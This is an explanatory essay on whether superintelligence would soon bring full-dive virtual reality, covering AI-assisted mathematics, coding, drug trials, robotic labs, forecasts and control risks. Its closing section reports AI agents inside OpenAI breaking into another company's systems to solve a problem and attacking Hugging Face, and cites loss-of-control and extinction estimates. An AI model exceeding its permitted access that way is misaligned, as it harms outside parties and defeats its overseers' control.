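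A lot of extra thought would be worthwhile if it got the implant right the first time. At a hundred times human speed, the superintelligence could do 300 years of thinking before the trial instead of 30, and the whole project would still take seven years instead of 10.3. But if the implant then failed in its third year for a reason that no existing data could have revealed, the next version would need three more years in living brains.

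## What AI has done so far for laboratory and clinical research

The numbers in that schedule were invented, but AI has already sped up some real research, and the results suggest which steps it can shorten. Mathematics and software should be the easiest cases, because nobody has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and computers can do much of the checking.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

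On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims progress on about 9% of them. It says the model fully solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%.

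One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros in only a sliver of the region where they might lie, and the new 199-page proof rules them out in a quarter of it. OpenAI also wrote this proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and Leech and colleagues report that others have repeated the check.

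Most of the results have no such guarantee, since only about 42% came with a complete Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and it revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

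Lean also checks only the code, which may not match the paper. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code still contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

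People have not become any faster at reading proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his own field, found seven relevant and only one formally verified, and said that acceptance would take time, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. In late October OpenAI claimed another major proof, 1,147 pages long, and kept it private while five physicists decided what to do with it.

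This slow reading might not matter much for a full-dive project. An engineer can use a theorem without understanding its proof, provided a computer has checked the right statement. Mathematics therefore fits the expectation of fast change better than the complaints suggest, but there is no equivalent of Lean for checking claims about brain tissue.

### More code than software

Software shows a similar gap between producing work and finishing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete tasks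 alone.

| Stage of the work | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think releases rose less because people still have to review the changes and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage. If thinking and experiments had the same elasticity, and thinking began with a 70% share, unlimited thinking would raise research output by only about 50%.

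Counting releases may understate the gain, because a release might contain more than it used to. On the other hand, total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, even though more new apps appeared there. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. They also had no data on software that companies write for internal use, and they warn that their figures may not apply to other fields.

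The code review bottleneck may also be temporary. An AI that people trusted to review code could remove most of it, and a superintelligence would presumably be trustworthy enough, at least technically. The elasticity of 0.25 therefore describes work with present tools and reviewers, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a project run entirely by machines.

### AlphaFold and the drugs that followed

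AlphaFold, an AI system, largely solved a hard problem in biology, which was predicting the shapes of proteins. Finding the shape of one protein by experiment could take months or years. In an international test in 2020, AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as experiments for most of the proteins. By 2022, Google DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. These shapes are useful to drug designers because many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein.

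Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, looked for a molecule that would bind to a protein linked to liver cancer. In 2023 it reported finding one within 30 days of choosing the protein as its target, after making only seven compounds. This first molecule bound rather weakly and needed a good deal more work.

AlphaFold has made the search for drug molecules faster by predicting the shapes of proteins, but patients in a trial still have to take the drug for as long as before. A protein's shape also doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient, or what else a drug will do in the body. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach the market, mostly because they don't work well enough or have harmful side effects.

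Several drugs that AI helped find have been given to patients in clinical trials. Researchers use phase 2 trials to look for early signs that a drug works, and phase 3 trials to test it in many more people.

| Drug and disease | What the computers did | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Physical simulation and machine learning helped to design the molecule | Two phase 3 trials, about 1,800 people | More than half improved by at least 90% on a severity score after 16 weeks |
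| Rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs | AI picked the protein to target and designed the molecule | Phase 2a, 71 people | Lung capacity rose by 98 ml in 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on a placebo |
| REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain | AI analysis of cell images matched an existing compound to the disease | Phase 2, 62 people | Early signs of benefit did not last, and the company dropped the drug in 2025 |

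Zasocitinib has the strongest result, but chemists and physical simulation contributed so much to it that calling it an AI-designed drug overstates AI's role. Rentosertib fits that description better, but the evidence for it is weaker because only 18 people received the highest dose and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for further testing, which usually takes 2.5 to 4 years. That saves 1 to 2.5 years of the 10 to 12 that drug companies say a new drug needs. The company chose the molecule in early 2021, and the phase 2a results appeared in June 2025. AI made little visible difference to the four years in between, which included safety studies, recruitment and dosing.

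REC-994 is the more instructive case for brain implants. After a year of treatment, the malformations appeared on scans to be shrinking in some patients on the higher dose, but longer follow-up didn't confirm this. A superintelligence with only the one-year scans would have had the same misleading data, though it might have doubted them more or never have chosen the compound.

*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a 2024 paper by Jayatunga and colleagues, found that 80 to 90% of the molecules passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That was well above the usual rate. About 40% passed phase 2, roughly the same as for other drugs, although few had reached that stage. If the pattern holds, AI has become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body but hasn't yet become better at knowing what to change in a disease. Full dive could have the same problem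 if an AI designed an electrode that stimulates exactly the intended cells, but nobody knew which cells produce the feeling of wet grass.

### Laboratories with robots

General-purpose AI models can now do some of the design work too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which two versions of the company's model Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the designs and found working ones for 14 of the targets. For at least four, the best design matched or exceeded the tightest binding previously reported. Anthropic notes that the laboratory testing still takes weeks.

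In another test by the company, Claude analysed measurements of a chemical sample in under 25 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, close to the laboratory's 96.33%. The results are self-reported, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A chemist needs 30 minutes to an hour for the analysis, so faster analysis could save at most an hour of the four days between the first measurement and the laboratory's finished report. The rest of that time presumably went on further tests, queues and other work, some of which a better-organised laboratory could avoid.

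Adaptyv Bio, one of the two testing companies, argues that AI needs automated laboratories that can make thousands of designs and send back the measurements. The company sells such testing, but others have reported gains from the same approach. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which GPT-5 planned the work of a robotic laboratory. Over six rounds, the robots tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and the protein's production cost fell by 40%.

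The robots ran a huge number of experiments in parallel, and each reaction took only hours, so the AI soon had results it could use to plan the next round. If each round required testing implants for a year, six rounds would take six years, however many robots were used. Also, the 40% saving was for a single protein that is easy to produce and measure.

Robots can also produce results faster than anyone can interpret them reliably. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the software had misidentified many of the products and that the lab had discovered no new materials. Automation had made the mixing and heating much faster, but experts still had to identify the products.

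### The enzyme that Claude found

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. It had asked about 950 copies of Claude to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, the agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20.

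One Claude agent noticed a row of short, evenly spaced DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the gene for an enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named the new system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that biologists already knew about the enzyme, but that Anthropic believes Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and a second, mysterious protein as parts of the same system.

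Claude's search took 21 hours, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that an expert might have needed weeks or months. Human scientists then made the enzyme system in the laboratory and confirmed that its CRISPR-like repeats produce distinct short pieces of RNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) acknowledges that nobody yet knows what the system does. Other scientists had not reviewed the paper when the company announced it.

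A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim that Claude had made the discovery by itself. He said his group had been studying these systems for four years and had used Claude regularly for three of them, giving it important findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he thought the new finding matched his team's work. He said his group's unpublished research might have influenced the model. Anthropic replied that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, that its biologists couldn't see them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system (Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* gives both accounts).

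Outsiders can't easily settle this because the Copenhagen group had not published its findings and only Anthropic can inspect what went into the model. Both accounts could be true, since two groups searching the same public data might find the same system independently. Amodei also said a Stanford team had described a similar but distinct system.

The case gives some support to Amodei's argument that existing data contain important unnoticed clues that many more researchers could find, but less than Anthropic's announcement suggests, because at least one human group says it had already noticed this one. Turning the finding into something useful could also take a long time. In the case of CRISPR, biologists needed decades to get from odd repeats to an editing tool. If ART turns out to be useful, the time it takes somebody to work out its function will be a better measure of the speed of AI-assisted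 biology than the 21-hour search.

### Can AI teach people to do experiments?

A superintelligence without robots would have to tell people what to do in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well AI could guide beginners. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use both the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

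The core of the work was a sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do them, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

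AI helped more with some parts of the work than with others. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

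The result was very different when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and programming tasks from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds.

The laboratory trial is weak evidence about a future superintelligence. The models it tested are more than a year old, and a better one would suggest fewer wrong reagents. Skilled technicians would also follow instructions better than undergraduates who had never done the work. But a full-dive project would depend on surgeons and technicians, at least until robots could replace them, and the trial shows how much of a model's knowledge can be lost when people have to carry out the work.

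### What slow results can prove

People who expect full dive within a few years of superintelligence can accept every result here, because none of these systems is a superintelligence. They can also point out that many of the delays came from mathematicians reading proofs, programmers reviewing code, and beginners learning to handle cells. A much better AI could take over the first two jobs, and robots might take over the third. Companies also report rapid automation of AI research, so today's tools may not remain a useful guide for long.

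The sceptics can reply that AI shortened the steps they expected it to. Searching, design and analysis became much faster, while work with patients, review and laboratory work took about as long as before. This fits Kelly's distinction between thinking and experimenting, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how slowly organisations change. It doesn't show that the slow steps would stay slow under a superintelligence, and delays in reviewing code are very weak evidence of how long an implant must remain in a brain. The drug trials are better evidence, because the slow part took place in patients' bodies.

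Drug trial results also lag behind advances in AI. Insilico chose rentosertib in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the drug's trial results can't show how well 2026 models design drugs. If an AI chose an equally good molecule in December 2026 and testing went at the same pace, results from the first small trial to look for a benefit would come around April 2031.

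## Does the arrival of superintelligence decide the date?

If implants take as long to test under a superintelligence as drugs take now, the date of full dive depends on more than the date of superintelligence. People who call superintelligence the deciding factor might accept that, because the phrase can mean three different things:

- **Necessary:** without superintelligence, full dive stays decades away.
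- **Sufficient:** with superintelligence, full dive follows soon.
- **The largest source of uncertainty:** learning when superintelligence will arrive would narrow down the date of full dive more than learning anything else.

The forum slogan that full dive will probably come with AGI and probably won't come without it combines two claims, that AGI is sufficient and that it is necessary, and either can be true without the other. If full dive depends on a theory of sensation that no human team would find, followed by thirty years of safety trials, superintelligence would be necessary for full dive but not sufficient for it to arrive quickly. If human teams were going to finish by 2050, and a superintelligence could finish in three years, it would be sufficient but not necessary. If everyone knew that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, it might still be necessary, but the only remaining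 uncertainty would be how long full dive would take after that.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. If it does, full dive has a 60% chance of existing by 2045, and if it doesn't, 3%. The total chance of full dive by 2045 is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.258, or 25.8%

About 93% of that total comes from cases where superintelligence arrives. Someone who became certain it would arrive would raise their estimate from 25.8% to 60%.

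Someone more pessimistic about brain implants might replace the 60% with 10% and keep the other numbers. The total would then fall to 5.8%, and would rise only to 10% if superintelligence were certain. More than two-thirds of the total still comes from the cases where superintelligence arrives, but even in those cases full dive would very probably not exist by 2045.

The table compares two sources of uncertainty, which are whether superintelligence will arrive by 2035 and whether full dive will follow by 2045 if it does. For each question, it shows how the estimate would change if we learned that the answer was yes or no, without learning the answer to the other.

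| Chance of full dive with superintelligence | Estimate now | Superintelligence will arrive | It won't arrive | Full dive would follow it | Full dive wouldn't follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25.8% | 60% | 3% | 41.8% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 10% | 3% | 41.8% | 1.8% |

The optimist and the pessimist agree about when superintelligence will arrive, but its arrival date is the largest source of uncertainty only for the optimist. The optimist should ask about superintelligence, because the answer would move their estimate by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with 19 for the question about full dive. The pessimist should ask about full dive, because the answer would move their estimate by an average of about 7 points, compared with 3 for superintelligence.

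The answer also depends on the 3% chance that ordinary AI and human engineers reach full dive by 2045 without superintelligence. If that chance were 30%, the optimist's total would be 42%, and much less of it would depend on superintelligence. The deadline matters too, because a 2150 deadline gives people far more time to develop full dive without superintelligence than a 2045 deadline does.

### When forecasters expect AGI

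Nobody knows the probabilities, but surveys, forecasting sites and prediction markets cover parts of the calculation. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the group's latest survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024 but AI Impacts published only in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. By 26 October 2026, about 1,900 people had answered a question about the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent and most aggressive forecast,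 from the AI Futures Project.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What they forecast | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
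| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | The first general AI system | November 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

Some of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the researchers put the two dates 56 years apart. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. It found a similar one in its 2023 survey, along with a lot of disagreement between individual researchers. People can therefore cite the same survey to argue that AGI is near or that it is far away.

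The forecast date for "every task" has also fallen quickly, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the survey a year later. Even the latest answers predate the automation of AI research that companies reported in 2026. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Only about 10% of the people it invited replied.

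Lifland and colleagues base their update mainly on a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI causes roughly 80% of the acceleration. They calculate from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, that result had a less than 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

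The surprise is a good reason for the forecasters to change their minds, but it is also a reason to doubt the model behind the new forecast. METR estimated Anthropic's progress at between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. But other experts have also moved their estimates earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

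Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews, 22.3% said it does and 3.9% said nobody could ever build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers at companies and universities, found them divided over whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion.

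### What they expect afterwards

Forecasts of AGI cover only part of the wait for full dive. In October 2026, the middle estimate among 357 Metaculus forecasters was that the first superintelligence would come 28 months after a "weak" AGI, with a range of about 8 to 117 months. A separate forecast on the site put weak AGI in September 2027, so superintelligence would follow in about January 2030, ten months before the site's date for the first general AI system. Adding middle estimates is a rough method, and the questions use different criteria and attract different people, but placing superintelligence before general AI shows that the forecasts are only loosely consistent.

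Experts used to expect a longer gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. People at a conference on AGI, who had chosen to work on the subject, gave higher figures (15% and 90%) than some of the most-cited researchers in AI (5% and 50%).

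In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts came closer to asking how fast other technology would advance. It asked researchers to assess the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), most of those who answered thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. However, these AI experts may know little about how long brain tissue takes to heal, and the question concerned technology in general, not brain interfaces.

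Forecasts of economic growth are much lower. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public three scenarios for AI progress to 2030. Even if AI progressed rapidly to something like AGI, every group except AI industry specialists expected growth of no more than about 4% a year. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters expected annual world economic growth of 7.4% five years after AGI. These forecasts are not evidence that most forecasters expect AGI to transform every industry within a few years.

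### Long life and uploaded minds

Very few people have forecast full dive itself, so its enthusiasts sometimes turn to forecasts of other distant technologies. One of these is longevity escape velocity, the point at which life expectancy rises by at least a year every year. In Metaculus' *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity*, 135 forecasters gave a median probability of 90% that superintelligence would come first. The mean was 81%, so a minority strongly disagreed. By 31 October 2025, there were 142 forecasters and the median had risen to 92%.

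That is not strong evidence that superintelligence is necessary, because the question is only about which will come first, if either happens by 2300. The answer would be yes if superintelligence arrived in 2030 and longevity escape velocity in 2290. Forecasters who expect superintelligence around 2030 will also expect it to arrive before almost all distant technologies, whether or not it helps anyone develop them.

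Other questions are more informative about the lag, but their answers conflict on whether technology would follow superintelligence quickly. In Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021), the estimate in October 2025 was May 2054, about 24 years after the date for superintelligence that the site's newer forecasts imply. But in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024), 88 forecasters put the chance at 65%. Effective treatments might exist for years before a whole country's life expectancy rose fast enough to reach escape velocity, which would explain part of the difference.

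The life extension question is one of a series of 33 that Metaculus opened in July 2024. The questions assume that AGI doesn't cause human extinction (Metaculus, *Five Years After AGI*, 2024). Another in the series, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), is about copying a human mind into software. The forecast for this rose from 1% in November 2025, with 76 forecasters, to 4.5% by October 2026, with 85. Forecasters gave uploading only a 0.5% chance of happening before AGI.

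Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that AGI is close to necessary for uploading but far from enough to bring it within five years. The 0.5% is weak evidence that AGI is necessary, because AGI may arrive too soon for uploading to come first. The 4.5% is better evidence that AGI is not enough. But uploading is probably harder than full dive, so someone could accept the 4.5% and still think full dive likely within five years.

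### Markets on full dive itself

Manifold, a prediction site where people bet mostly with play money, has hosted several markets on full dive. In April 2025, *Full VR Brain Computer Interface before 2032?* stood at 13%. Markets with the same criteria stood at 15% for before 2033 and 21% for before 2034.

The criteria require far more than the beach walk by a single volunteer. The device must reproduce sight, hearing, smell, touch, taste, acceleration and body position so well that users can't tell the result from the real world, while the body stays nearly still. It must work for an hour every day for a year, and at least 50 people must have tried it successfully in trials that began at least a year before the deadline. In at least four of nine listed countries, nine in ten adult consumers must be able to obtain one, and a year's use must cost less than 10% of median income. At least 2% of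 adults must already have one installed.

Related markets gave a 69% chance of AGI and a 40% chance of superintelligence before 2032. If full dive could come only through superintelligence, the 13% chance of full dive would imply about a one-in-three chance once superintelligence had arrived (13% divided by 40%). Developers would have to invent the device, test it for a year and sell it to millions of people before 2032, which few of the people who expect rapid change would predict.

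The prices probably don't reflect such a bold belief. Only eight people had traded in the market, for a total of 491 mana, less than half the 1,000 mana Manifold was offering new users. Manifold's *Full VR Brain Computer Interface before 2031?* had six traders and 190 mana in January 2025, and neither figure had changed by May.

Manifold's *When will FDVR be released to the public?* has only three traders and a badly written rule. The traders put 44% on 2035 to 2040 and 23% on the five years before that. But the market pays out on "Other" if FDVR isn't released by the end of 2030, so anyone who bet on a later date would lose even if they were right. In another Manifold market, *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded*, six traders gave mind uploading a 34% chance by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with Metaculus, where forecasters expect AGI in 2030 and give uploading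 a 4.5% chance within five years of AGI.

### Why these forecasts are weak evidence

Forecasters improve mainly by learning from their mistakes, but no forecast about what follows superintelligence has yet been tested. A good record on elections or inflation shows some skill at weighing evidence, but that skill may not carry over to an event without precedent. Long deadlines also remove the reward for being right. The organisers of XPT, a forecasting tournament held in 2022, therefore rewarded people on some long-run questions for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* uses the tournament's answers to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. The estimate is 2060 based on superforecasters' answers and 2046 based on AI experts' answers, with ranges that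 run for decades on either side.

Readers also misunderstand what forecasters have predicted. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, in which titotal seems to have played an important part. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress had happened, which is a forecast of other people's opinions. An expert who was certain that the other 77% would say it hadn't happened would also have answered 23%.

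Estimates can change a great deal without any news about the technology. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* stood at 35% in January 2025, when 49 people had answered. Nine months later, after 39 more people had answered, it stood at 65%, although no treatment had made people live radically longer in the meantime. Some of the earlier respondents may also have changed their minds about AI. A market or survey on full dive could move just as far for the same reasons.

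### Control, purpose and pace

Even an accurate forecast of what superintelligence could do wouldn't settle the date, because people might lose control of it. In the AI Impacts survey from December 2024, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the average answer was about 18%. Some specialists now consider the risk more urgent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

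Researchers worry that people will hand over more and more tasks to systems that pursue a goal by dangerous or illegal means. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the example of about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI that broke into another company's systems to solve a problem.

Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. This figure isn't directly comparable with the AI Impacts one, because the AI Impacts question has no five-year limit and also counts outcomes in which humans survive but lose power. Forecasters also have little incentive to predict extinction, since they couldn't be rewarded if it happened.

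If people do keep control, somebody must still want full dive enough to direct a superintelligence towards it. Its owners could use it to cure diseases, design weapons or make better chips instead. Merge Labs has a reason to work on brain interfaces, and doctors want implants that restore sight, touch and movement, so much of the work might happen without anyone aiming for full dive. But no patient needs a device that keeps a healthy body still while the user walks through a simulated world. A small group of enthusiasts could pay to develop that device if access to superintelligence is cheap, but they will need permission if a few companies or governments keep it to themselves.

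These conditions could lower the estimate in the earlier example, even if the technology is no harder to build. Suppose the 60% is only the chance that a superintelligence would be able to produce full dive by 2045. If people have an 85% chance of keeping control of it, and somebody then has an 80% chance of directing it to this aim, the chance that it produces full dive by 2045 is 41%. The total chance of full dive by that date falls from 25.8% to about 18%.

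Companies can also slow the arrival of superintelligence. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and in September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little. He said companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics quoted in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, thinks safety is becoming a more direct limit on developing leading models.

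Many researchers support slowing AI development, but it is hard to measure how many. In December 2024, 34% of those in the AI Impacts survey preferred slower progress over the next five years, and 34% preferred faster progress. Nearly 40% of the Cybernews sample wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't establish a trend. Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecast for 2027 assumes no such slowdown, so it won't come true if they succeed.

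Pauses of a few weeks would hardly affect when full dive arrives. A long pause might delay it by less than the length of the pause, because brain-implant trials could continue in the meantime. Suppose superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 and needed ten years to produce full dive, including four years to watch how patients tolerate an implant that engineers can already build. If governments delayed superintelligence until 2035 and companies ran the four-year trial during the delay, only six years of work would remain and full dive would arrive in 2041 instead of 2040, provided the superintelligence could use the implant they had tested.
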